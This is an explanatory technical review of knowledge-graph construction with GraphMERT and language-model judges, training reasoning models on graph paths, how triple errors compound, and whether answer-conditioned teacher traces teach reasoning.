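A program cuts the book into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens. Qwen3-14B reads each passage and lists the entities and the relations between them, choosing from 40 relations such as "releases", "inhibits" and "projects to". The prompt tells it to extract only what the passage states directly. Two other models, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Nemo-12B, then judge whether each triple is accurate in the context of the book, and the program keeps only the triples that both accept.

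The judges rejected 1,843 triples and kept 6,157. The total is exactly 8,000, which suggests that Stephen and Jha checked a fixed-size batch rather than everything in the book. The kept triples form the seed graph, which a small model called GraphMERT uses as examples to propose more. After the same two-model check, the full graph had 9,187 entities and 19,755 triples.

More than two-thirds of the triples therefore came from GraphMERT. Stephen and Jha say their method uses only information from a single textbook, but they used GraphMERT to go beyond what the book states explicitly. The judges probably had to rely on their own knowledge to check many of GraphMERT's proposals.

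### How GraphMERT proposes a triple

Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *GraphMERT*, trained a model with only 80 million parameters on text and triples together. They used it to build a graph about diabetes from 350,000 abstracts of medical papers and a seed of 28,533 UMLS triples.

Each input is a passage of 128 tokens, with seven empty slots attached to every token. If the passage mentions an entity from the seed graph, the program can put the other end of a triple in that entity's slots. A passage about kidney disease might have "anaemia" in the slots, with "causes" as the connecting relation. The program then hides some words in the passage and the full contents of some slots, and GraphMERT learns to predict both:

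$$L = L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{slot}}$$

Each part is mainly the negative log-probability of the hidden tokens. To predict what is in a slot, GraphMERT combines the relation with the entity's name and also uses the surrounding passage. It gives nearby words more influence by multiplying their attention weights (which control how much one token affects another) by

$$\lambda^{\text{GELU}(\sqrt{d} - p)}$$

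where $d$ is the number of steps between two tokens, $p$ is a learned number and GELU is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative inputs. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, as in the diabetes model, and $p$ at 1, a word one step away keeps its full weight. A word four steps away keeps about 65%, and a word nine steps away about 37%.

To find a new triple, the program gives the trained model a passage, an entity in it and a relation, with the slots for the second entity hidden. For one abstract about fatty liver disease and a citrus compound, the relation was "cause of", and GraphMERT's 20 most likely tokens included "liver", "steatosis" and "fibrosis". A helper model, Qwen3-32B, may combine these tokens into a phrase but may not add others. It selected "fibrosis", giving the triple (non-alcoholic fatty liver disease, cause of, fibrosis). A final filter removes triples whose meaning is too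 far from the passage. It cut about 1.5 million candidates to 138,201, or 109,293 without repeats.

GraphMERT learns from the whole collection, so it can supply a fact that the passage leaves out. This helps it find more links, but the source listed for a triple may not support that triple.

Belova and colleagues recommend a seed with 100 to 1,000 examples of each relation, and trained on about 125 million tokens of text. Stephen and Jha had one book and an average of 154 triples per relation, so the rarer relations probably had fewer than 100. They don't report how many of GraphMERT's proposals the judges rejected.

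### How accurate are the extracted triples?

Belova and colleagues had two language models judge GraphMERT's diabetes triples and triples that larger models extracted from the same abstracts. "Supported" means the judge found the triple well formed and backed by its source passage. "Valid" means the judge accepted the triple without seeing the passage. All figures are percentages.

| Source of triples | Supported, Qwen3-32B as judge | Supported, Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Valid, Qwen3-32B as judge | Valid, Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge |
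|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMERT | 69.8 | 79.7 | 68.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.2 | 49.1 | 43.0 | 66.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.4 | 73.3 | 56.9 | 68.8 |
| UMLS seed | – | – | 53.4 | 82.5 |

GraphMERT clearly beats Qwen3-32B, which has 400 times as many parameters. The result against Grok 4 Fast, a much larger model, depends on the judge and the measure. Removing the triples that Qwen3-32B had labelled invalid raised the supported share of GraphMERT's triples to 76.9%.

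The last row shows that such percentages are a poor guide to the true error rate. Qwen3-32B accepted barely half of the triples from UMLS, which experts curated, and rejected 34.7% outright, while Gemini rejected 1.1%. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello conclude that language models are unreliable for estimating a graph's accuracy directly. They instead use the models' predictions to help choose a sample for people to check. For the neuroscience graph, experts could estimate the error rate to within a few percentage points by checking a random sample of 400 triples.

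Some extraction errors would do particular damage in a reasoning path. One GraphMERT triple is (diabetes mellitus, cause of, tuberculosis), but a bacterium causes tuberculosis, and diabetes only raises the risk of infection. Another links gestational diabetes to "twin" instead of "twin pregnancy". Qwen3-32B produced (diabetes, has finding site, urban area), misinterpreting "site" as a place instead of a part of the body.

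Belova and colleagues also had a language model look up facts in each graph to answer 69 diabetes-related questions from ICD-Bench. The model scored 59.4% with GraphMERT's graph, 53.1% with the seed alone and 50.2% with Qwen3-32B's graph. GraphMERT's 9.2-point lead over Qwen3-32B amounts to about six questions. The researchers chose GraphMERT's filter settings based on results from this same test, and Qwen3-32B's graph did better under some other settings.

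### What a second judge adds

Requiring two judges to agree works best when they make different mistakes. If each judge wrongly accepts a share $p$ of the false triples, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false triples. Out of 1,000 false triples, 40 would pass both judges if their errors were independent, but 74 would pass both if their errors had a correlation of 0.21.

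Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured that correlation among ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The judges were choosing the better of two responses, so the correlation may differ when they judge triples. For three leading commercial models from different companies, the correlation was 0.56, and at that level 130 of the 1,000 false triples would get through.

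Stephen and Jha chose judges from different model families. This is sensible because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that commercial models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. For validating graph facts, Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) report in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* that relying on agreement among several models does not consistently work better than using a single model.

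Strict checking also discards true facts. Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, had a language model check equal numbers of true and false biomedical statements against retrieved text. The model accepted only 44% of the true statements, though 88% of the statements it accepted were true. Newer models may do better, but some of the 1,843 triples missing from the neuroscience seed were probably correct.

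### Training on the neuroscience graph

Stephen and Jha searched the finished graph for paths of one to five hops, then pruned them. They penalised hubs, the 1% of entities with the most links, and gave less weight to vague relations such as "associated with" and "part of". They also dropped any path whose ends were already directly linked. This last rule favours questions that need indirect reasoning, but it can remove the explanation of a known link. For example, if the graph linked diabetes directly to anaemia, the rule would drop the path through kidney disease.

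Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions and traces, so the training material contains Gemini's knowledge as well as the textbook's. Fine-tuning used about 14,000 one-hop and 25,000 two-hop questions, and reinforcement learning used another 5,000 two-hop questions. The test had 1,000 questions each for three, four and five hops.

A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, with a penalty for very long responses. The path reward applied only to correct answers:

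$$R_{\text{path}} = \min\big((0.8 \cdot \text{coverage} + 0.3 \cdot I)\,\phi,\ 0.8\big)$$

The symbols mean the same as in Kansal and Jha's formula, but here the cap has an effect. An attempt without repetition receives the full 0.8 once it covers 62.5% of the path, so it can omit more than a third of the terms without lowering that value.

As in Kansal and Jha's version, the path reward can still favour some attempts over others when all are correct. The model made four attempts per question. If it was right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, all four attempts would be correct on 66% of questions.

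### Results and missing comparisons

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Three hops | Four hops | Five hops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 88.7 | 88.3 | 84.8 | 87.3 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9 | 85.2 | 82.2 | 84.8 |

Fine-tuning accounts for 9.2 of the 11.4 points gained. Reinforcement learning adds the other 2.2, which the choice of 3,000 questions would not easily explain. But Stephen and Jha did not test rewarding only correct answers, so these results can't show what the path reward contributed. In Kansal and Jha's experiments, rewarding only the answer produced most of the improvement.

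Stephen and Jha emphasise that reinforcement learning helped most at five hops, by 3.2 points compared with 2.0 at three. With 1,000 questions at each length, that 1.2-point difference could easily be chance. They also argue that reinforcement learning would not have worked without fine-tuning first, because the untrained model would miss the path reward on an estimated 15% to 20% of attempts. They did not test this, and a model that succeeds on four attempts out of five still gets plenty of feedback. When Kansal and Jha tried reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first, most of their models improved, though by less than with fine-tuning.

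Stephen and Jha explain the growing gap between their model and Gemini by estimating that each extra hop adds a 1.5% chance of error for their model and 2.8% for Gemini. But at 1.5% per hop, their model should answer about 96% of three-hop questions correctly, and it answered 90.7%. About half of its mistakes on those questions must have another cause.

Several of the paper's figures also disagree:

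- The table gives leads over Gemini of 3.8, 4.7 and 5.8 points at three, four and five hops. The discussion says that the lead grows from 4.4 points at three hops to 7.1 at four, and the conclusion gives an average of 5.5.
- Stephen and Jha say that 13,919 one-hop questions cover every triple in the seed graph. The seed has 6,157 triples and the full graph has 19,755, so the number fits neither.

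These inconsistencies don't change the ranking in the table. The larger limitation, shared by ICD-Bench, is that all the test questions come from the training graph, which puts Gemini at a disadvantage. Stephen and Jha acknowledge that they haven't tested open-ended questions or knowledge from outside the book.

### A trace that leaves out the path

In the paper's main example, researchers have silenced small neurons with short connections in mice. The animals have normal strength and reflexes but cannot make precise movements. Stephen and Jha say that the model's trace follows a path from local interneurons (cells that relay signals to nearby neurons) to the cerebellum, then to sensorimotor transformations and voluntary movement.

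The trace repeats the symptoms from the question, followed by the claim that they suggest a problem with adapting "motor commands based on predicted sensory consequences", which is almost the exact wording of the correct option. It doesn't mention interneurons or the cerebellum. It then rules out the other options because strength, muscle tone and reflexes are normal. One of these steps is doubtful, since normal strength and reflexes don't show that an animal can produce the rhythm of walking.

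In the printed trace, Stephen and Jha bold the terms that they match to the graph. Some of these, such as "rhythmic pattern generation" and "postural stability", come from the wrong answer options. The model reaches the correct answer by elimination, and the trace shows none of the intermediate steps on the path. Stephen and Jha leave a systematic count of how often traces follow their paths to future work, so the claim that the model reasons along the graph rests mainly on examples like this one.

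They also describe three patterns in the model's mistakes, but don't count them. The most frequent is following the wrong link from an entity that has many. In one case, the model correctly stated that neurons in the cortex release glutamate, a chemical messenger, but then moved on to memory formation in the hippocampus when it should have followed the signals from the cortex to the striatum, a region that helps control movement. In other cases, the model confused similar entities, such as the NMDA and AMPA receptors for glutamate. It also sometimes chose the wrong relation, such as saying that a substance inhibits a process it only modulates. The relation list may contribute to this, since "modulates", "regulates" and "inhibits" overlap in meaning.

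### How errors build up along a path

If a share $a$ of triples is correct and errors are independent, the chance that all $N$ triples on a path are correct is $a^N$. With 95% of triples correct, a three-hop path is fully correct 86% of the time and a five-hop path 77% of the time.

Measured accuracy varies widely between graphs. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives estimates of 99% for Freebase and over 95% for YAGO2, which draws on Wikipedia. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that about 26% of the triples in NELL, an automatically built graph, are wrong.

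In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) checked DBpedia triples by hand. They found that 235 of 1,243 triples about well-known subjects (19%) were invalid or doubtful, as were 11 of 208 about random subjects (5%). They looked for triples that made no sense, such as one giving a man's occupation as Baghdad, and accepted sensible ones even if they were inaccurate, so the share of false triples could be higher.

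| Graph | Triples accepted | Three-hop path fully correct | Five-hop path fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| YAGO2 | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| DBpedia, well-known subjects | 81% | 53% | 35% |
| NELL | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| GraphMERT, diabetes, Qwen3-32B as judge | 70% | 34% | 17% |

The last two columns are rough, because the studies define an acceptable triple differently and real errors are not independent. If errors cluster around a few entities, more paths will be error-free, but one bad triple at a well-connected entity can introduce an error into hundreds of paths. Checks on the finished questions may also remove some bad paths before training.

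A simple check can remove many malformed triples. Andrade and colleagues compared each entity's type with the type the relation expects, so a city could not be listed as an "occupation". After they improved some of the relation definitions, 98% of the triples that passed were valid, but the check also discarded 27% of the valid ones. It would catch a triple that places diabetes in an "urban area", but not a false link between two diseases.

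Missing triples can also break paths. In *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (2026), small models extracted family relationships from stories and recovered about 71% of the true facts. If the gaps were independent, only about 36% of three-hop chains would be complete. An early mistake, such as recording a sister as a cousin, could also make every later step wrong.

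### When every triple is true

Even a perfect graph can produce a misleading path, as the glutamate mistake shows. Neurons in the cortex release glutamate, and glutamate takes part in memory formation in the hippocampus, but the glutamate released at one connection doesn't act at the other. A program could join these two triples into the same path because both name glutamate, and each triple would pass a check against the textbook.

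Medicine has more dangerous cases. Consider these triples:

- (aspirin, may treat, fever)
- (fever, symptom of, dengue)

Both triples are true, but a trace that concludes that aspirin is a good treatment for a patient with dengue would be wrong, because aspirin increases the risk of bleeding. Neither triple records this exception, which depends on the combination of drug and disease.

A path can also be right in general but wrong for a particular patient. Diabetes can cause anaemia through kidney disease, but if a patient's kidneys are healthy, the cause may be metformin, a diabetes drug that can lower vitamin B12. A trace written from the kidney disease path would sound convincing and might lead a doctor to miss the vitamin B12 deficiency.

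A chain of "may cause" links also becomes weaker with each hop. If one condition leads to a second in 20% of patients, and the second leads to a third in 20% of those cases, only 4% of patients with the first condition develop the third by this route. A graph without probabilities does not distinguish this path from one in which each step almost always follows.

Sometimes a triple leaves out too much to combine safely with others. Stephen and Jha use (dopamine, inhibits, striatum) to illustrate a path. Dopamine inhibits some cells in the striatum and excites others, depending on their receptors, so reasoning from this triple could lead to opposite conclusions about movement. They propose adding finer subtypes to the graph, which would help here. Triples that also recorded where, when and in whom a relation holds would prevent more of these errors, but would be harder to extract from a textbook.

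### Training on wrong facts

The most direct evidence on corrupted graphs comes from Amelio and colleagues' test of EgoFine, in which corrupting 5% of the triples lowered the share of correct first guesses by 11 points. The test measured recall of single relations, however, and other experiments suggest that the general skill of combining facts depends less on whether the facts are true.

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning on puzzles and fictional worlds improved on real questions that require several facts, though training on real questions of the same kind worked better. The fictional facts could not have supplied the answers, so the models must have become better at combining what they already knew. A gain after training on a graph is therefore weak evidence that the graph's facts are correct.

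Flawed reasoning can also do little harm, at least in mathematics. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on increasing proportions of traces with invented formulas and wrong answers, and moderate proportions did little damage. This is possibly because the flawed traces, which a larger Gemma model wrote, were easier for the smaller model to predict than correct human solutions. A wrong formula may do little harm to a model that has already learned the right one, but the model may have learned nothing that would correct an error in a rare fact about a drug.

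A system can also score well with a damaged graph. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) altered the graphs that question-answering and recommendation systems consulted. The systems performed about as well with the altered graphs, even though these differed greatly from the originals in meaning and structure. These systems looked facts up and did not learn from written traces, but the result shows that a model can benefit from a graph without relying on what its triples mean.

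None of these experiments had a teacher write traces from a deliberately damaged graph and then tested the student on independently checked facts. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), which trained models on synthetic multi-hop data that included some invented facts, leaves open how those facts affect factual accuracy. The neuroscience test can't measure this effect either, because it takes its correct answers from the training graph, as ICD-Bench does.

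## Does a trace written with the answer in view teach reasoning?

In reverse generation, the teacher is given the question, the answer and often the path, while the student will be given only the question. In the notation used earlier, the teacher's traces come from $p(r \mid q, a)$, but the student has to write from $p(r \mid q)$. The trace about the patient with diabetes can go straight to his kidneys because the teacher was given the answer, low haemoglobin. A student given only the description of a tired, breathless man has no such reason to start with the kidneys.

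A trace written with the answer in view may be post-hoc rationalisation, reasoning that justifies an answer already fixed. Every step can still be true, so a filter on the final answer, such as MedReason's, will keep it.

A visible answer steers the teacher. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaced the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a randomly chosen wrong one. Teachers shown the wrong answer ended at it four to five times as often as teachers shown no answer.

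### Three measures of anchoring

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, propose three ways to measure how much a trace depends on an answer its writer could see. For example, suppose the question about the patient has no answer options and the answer is "a low haemoglobin level".

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's words that turn up in the trace. It leaves out common function words and any word that is already in the question:

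$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\,\min\big(n_r(w),\, n_a(w)\big)}{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\, n_a(w)}$$

Here $n_r(w)$ and $n_a(w)$ are the counts of the word $w$ in the trace and in the answer, and $\text{idf}(w)$ gives rare words more weight. The short trace in the first section contains "haemoglobin" and "level" but not "low". If "haemoglobin" has a weight of 4 and the other two words a weight of 1 each, the score is 5/6, or 83%.

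Trajectory anchoring compares how uncertain a model is about each next token with and without the answer in view:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(q, r_{<t}) - H(q, a, r_{<t})\Big]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the trace. Suppose the trace has reached "Long-standing diabetes often damages the". Given only the question, the model might assign equal probability to the kidneys, nerves, eyes and heart, which is an entropy of 2 bits. If adding the answer leaves only two of these, equally likely, the entropy falls to 1 bit, so the gap at that token is 1 bit. To save computing time, Peng and colleagues measured the gap at five points in each trace instead of at every token.

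Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the trace removes:

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(a \mid q, r) - \ell(a \mid q)}{-\ell(a \mid q)}$$

where $\ell$ is the average base-2 logarithm of the probability of each token in the answer, and any score outside the range from 0 to 1 moves to the nearer end. If the average token has a probability of 1/16 without the trace and 1/4 with it, $\ell$ rises from −4 to −2 and the score is 0.5.

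Two of these measures would need changes for medical examinations. When a question lists its options, every word of the answer is already in the question, so lexical anchoring is zero by definition. Any good argument for low haemoglobin raises probabilistic anchoring, because it makes that answer easier to predict, whether or not its writer had seen it. This matters less for the long chat replies that Peng and colleagues used as answers. A chat question has many acceptable replies, and traces written without access to the reply reduced the uncertainty about its exact wording by less than 1%.

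### Hiding the answer or planning first

One possible remedy is to tell the teacher not to reveal the answer, which Peng and colleagues tried on questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. One prompt told the teacher three times not to hint at the answer, and a stronger one also threatened punishment for any leak. Another method had the teacher write an abstract plan, or skeleton, before the trace. The table gives the results on a scale where 0 is the average for traces written without the answer and 50 is the median of the four methods.

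| Method | Shared words | Token-level dependence | Answer recoverable from trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reverse generation | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told more strongly | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the teacher to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words but increased the token-level dependence. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, where a person has to keep checking for the idea in order to avoid it. They have not yet tested whether anything similar happens inside the model. The increase was small with Qwen3-8B, from 49.6 to 50.8, and an earlier measure, which they have since dropped, showed no reliable increase. It is safer to conclude that such instructions remove some of the answer's words without removing its influence.

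MedReason and the pipeline by Dedhia and colleagues use the same kind of instruction, so the natural tone of their traces is not evidence that the traces are free of anchoring.

The skeleton method replaces the prohibition with a task. From the question and answer, the teacher first writes a numbered list of steps. Each step has one of eight labels (plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarise, backtrack, reflect or branch) and a short description of an operation, without its result. For example, a step may say "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". A skeleton for the patient with diabetes might be:

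> 1. Plan: decide what kind of problem could link the symptoms.
> 2. Retrieve: recall the long-term complications of the patient's disease.
> 3. Branch: compare the complications that could cause these symptoms.
> 4. Evaluate: use the history to rule out other causes.
> 5. Infer: predict how the most likely complication would change a blood test.

The teacher then writes the trace, with one paragraph for each step. In the third step, it has to compare complications, where an ordinary trace might name the kidneys at once. Finishing the plan before starting the trace appears to matter. When Peng and colleagues mixed the two, one student's score on ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests, fell from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the 50.8 from ordinary reverse generation.

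However, the answer stays visible in both stages. Peng and colleagues prove that the skeleton can carry only limited information about the answer, but they can't prove this for the finished trace. When they swapped the visible answer for a different one, the content words of the skeleton-based traces changed almost as much as those of ordinary traces (0.86 versus 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1).

MedResearcher-R1's masked outlines use a similar idea and go further, because the teacher has to find the entities for itself.

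### What the students learned

To test whether less anchoring makes better training data, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on traces for 100,000 LMArena questions. They also tried a distilled version of the skeleton method, which first fine-tunes the teacher to write skeletons and traces in the right format. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-8B. MultiChallenge tests long conversations, GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2025 has 30 competition mathematics problems.

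| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Ordinary reverse generation | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Told more strongly | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, distilled | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

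The distilled skeleton method did best on every test, but it still left the student almost 26 points below its starting score on AIME. The paper gives no scores from before training for ArenaHard and MultiChallenge, so it is unclear whether any of the methods improved the student on those tests.

Peng and colleagues describe the fall in AIME score from 70.0 to 33.3 as the most striking evidence that rationalised traces teach harmful habits. They also acknowledge that the training questions were general chat with little mathematics, which could lower the score by itself. The length of the traces is another possible cause. The traces that Peng and colleagues measured for anchoring averaged about 350 tokens, while reasoning models often write more than 10,000 on a competition problem. If the students' training traces were similarly short, four passes through 100,000 of them could teach a model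 to stop reasoning too soon, whether or not the traces' writer had seen the answers. The AIME comparison includes no student trained on answer-blind traces, so it doesn't show how much of the fall is due to anchoring.

The differences between the trained students are better evidence, because the questions and answers were the same. The prompted skeleton method beat ordinary reverse generation by 6.7 points on AIME, which is two problems out of 30. The distilled version gained more, but its teacher had also learned from reasoning by Qwen3-Max, a stronger model, so less anchoring may not be the only reason for the gain. The printed loss for that version also includes the answer in the student's inputs, although the student won't have it at test time.

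Peng and colleagues included a comparison on ArenaHard, using 16,000 training questions, in which the teacher did not see the answers. The teacher answered each question without help, either once or three times, and when it made three attempts, it chose the one it judged best. They ran the experiment with two teachers.

| Training traces | Qwen3-Max-Preview as teacher | Kimi 2.5 as teacher |
|---|---|---|
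| Answer-blind, one attempt | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Answer-blind, best of three | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary reverse generation | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Skeleton first | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Skeleton first, distilled | 55.1 | 44.0 |

A single answer-blind attempt did slightly better than ordinary reverse generation, so a developer whose teacher model can answer the questions has little reason to use the ordinary method. Skeleton-based traces did better than answer-blind ones, though only narrowly with Kimi 2.5 unless distilled. Seeing the answer therefore does not have to make a trace worse for training, at least on open-ended questions.

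### Answer-blind controls in mathematics

A later experiment includes the control missing from the AIME comparison. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write two kinds of trace for the same mathematics problems, one from the problem alone and the other from the problem, the correct answer and a request for reasoning that reached it. They kept 935 problems for which both kinds of trace reached the correct answer, then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each kind. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

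| Test | Untrained | Answer-blind traces | Answer-visible traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | – | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | – | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 41.9 | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 54.9 | 54.8 | 54.0 |

Showing the teacher the answer lowered the student's score by 16.2 points on MATH-500 and 27.2 on AIME, although every trace in both sets was correct. The shorter length of the answer-visible traces did not cause the drop. When Lee and colleagues cut the answer-blind traces to match, the student still scored 95.0 on MATH-500. Answer-visible traces can therefore seriously lower a student's scores by themselves, even when the training questions are all mathematics. The 27.2-point drop was smaller than the 36.7-point drop in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

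Much of the damage came from traces that stated the answer early. The teacher mentioned the answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 47% of the time when it was shown the answer, and 27% of the time when it wasn't. A student trained only on the answer-visible traces that mentioned the answer early scored 64.2 on MATH-500, while one trained on the rest of the answer-visible traces scored 86.2. Deleting the line where the answer first appeared, about 1.4% of a typical trace, raised the lower score to 88.8.

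The instruction also mattered more than whether the teacher saw the answer. When Lee and colleagues left the answer in the prompt but told the teacher to derive the result from scratch and state it only at the end, the student scored 90.7. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7 and 94.3, close to the score when the teacher did not see the answer. This is consistent with the success of the skeleton method, which also gives the teacher something to work through, whereas the prompts that failed in Peng and colleagues' experiment mostly told the teacher what to leave out.

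Lee and colleagues also tried STaR's method, which shows the teacher the answer only for problems it has failed. Adding these hinted traces to the ones written without the answer lowered the MATH-500 score from 95.2 to 91.2, whereas hints had improved GPT-J's results on everyday questions. GPT-J was a weak model and could learn a lot from the problems it had failed. Qwen3-8B could already solve almost everything on the test, so bad habits could lower its score more than extra examples could raise it.

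The loss on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models that each trained on their own traces. It was larger for models whose answers moved further toward the start of the trace when they could see them. A developer could therefore compare a few hundred traces written with the answer in view and a few hundred written without it before choosing a teacher. Training on another model's traces can also do harm, as traces from two unrelated teachers lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.8 and 10.2 points. This setup is closer to the usual graph pipeline, in which the teacher and student are different models.

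### Losing the habit of doubt

A rationalised trace may do harm because of what it leaves out. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model solve 100 hard mathematics problems with different amounts of help, and counted words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model saw | Tokens per response | Words of doubt per response |
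|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and final write-up | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Problem and full solution, with reasoning | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct unaided responses or 800 correct guided ones. It scored 37.9 on AIME 2025 before training, 40.0 after training on unaided responses and 12.7 after training on guided ones. The guided responses were only about a sixth as long, and the researchers did not match the lengths, so having fewer words of doubt may not explain the whole difference. In a separate test, they penalised words of doubt during reinforcement learning, and accuracy also fell, though less sharply.

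Chemistry gave the opposite result. In earlier work by other researchers, a model that could see the solution guided a student model's own attempts token by token. The student wrote shorter answers and improved faster than with GRPO. Kim and colleagues suggest this worked because the chemistry questions came in only six types, all of which appeared in both training and testing. A student needs doubt when a problem is new, but not when it has seen the same kind many times.

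Medical training sets built from a graph might behave like the chemistry set on their own benchmarks and like the mathematics set elsewhere. QwQ-Med-3's high score on ICD-Bench and slight decline on MedQA fit this pattern. But Dedhia and colleagues did not train a version on traces written without the path, so the prompts, question style and teacher could explain these results just as well.

The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. Medical models mostly take multiple-choice tests, and Lee and colleagues found no harm on these, arguing that picking an option takes little derivation. However, their untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while Peng and colleagues report 58.1% for the same model. Lee and colleagues' version may have done little reasoning on this test, and damage to its reasoning would then hardly show. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reverse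 generation lowered the GPQA-Diamond score by 8.6 points.

### When the teacher also has evidence

In these mathematics and chat experiments, the teacher received an answer or a worked solution. A graph pipeline also gives the teacher evidence, which is closer to the setup in *LONGFAITH* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), where the evidence came from documents. That teacher saw a question, the answer and the passages that support it, and wrote a trace that cited the passages by number. The student then learned to produce this trace from the question and 20 documents, most of them irrelevant. Yang and colleagues call such traces faithful, by which they mean that the documents support them.

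They made 2,000 traces for questions from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, and removed one ingredient at a time. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly on 500 questions from each test.

| Teacher's material | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passages and answer, with citations | 40.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
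| Supporting passages and answer, no citations | 40.2 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| All documents, no answer | 30.4 | 55.8 | 56.6 |
| Answer, no documents | 20.0 | 55.8 | 47.4 |

On MuSiQue, the student did about ten points better when its teacher had seen the answer and the supporting passages. But the teacher that hadn't seen the answer also had to find the right passages among all 20 documents, and nobody removed its wrong answers. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of seeing the answer from the effects of having the right passages and removing errors. The gap might have been much smaller if both teachers had been given the same passages and traces with wrong final answers had been filtered out.

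On the other two tests, answer-blind traces did as well or better. The largest difference was on HotpotQA questions that compare two things, where the answer-blind version scored 64.8% and the full version 37.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the form of the answers. MuSiQue's answers are names, so when asked whether two directors came from the same country, the student reasoned correctly that both came from India but answered "India" instead of "yes". They think the answer-blind traces, being less tidy, left the student freer to explore.

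The last row is the most relevant to graphs. When the teacher had the answer but no documents, the MuSiQue score was half what it was with the supporting passages. In one example, the teacher contradicted the documents because it relied on its own knowledge of Panama's colonial history. This gap did not appear on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so evidence does not always help. On questions like those in training, though, the answer alone gave the teacher much less to build a useful trace from. Citations made little difference on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, but they may still help a reader check the steps.

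### What a path gives away

A path from a graph has the same advantage as the supporting passages. A teacher that is given only the patient's low haemoglobin could explain it by blood loss, poor diet or a vitamin deficiency. The path commits the teacher to kidney disease, a recognised complication of diabetes, and a program or a doctor can check both triples. A teacher that follows the path also has to discuss diabetes and the kidneys first, so it may be less likely to state the answer in the opening lines. Stating the answer that early caused most of the harm in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

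The cost is that the path has already settled the hardest part of the problem. Diabetes has many complications, and a student has to decide which of them matters for this patient. The choice is visible if the trace's probability is written as a sum over the possible paths $\pi$:

$$p(r \mid q) = \sum_{\pi} p(\pi \mid q)\; p(r \mid q, \pi)$$

The teacher, with the path in hand, does only the work of the last factor. The student needs the first one as well.

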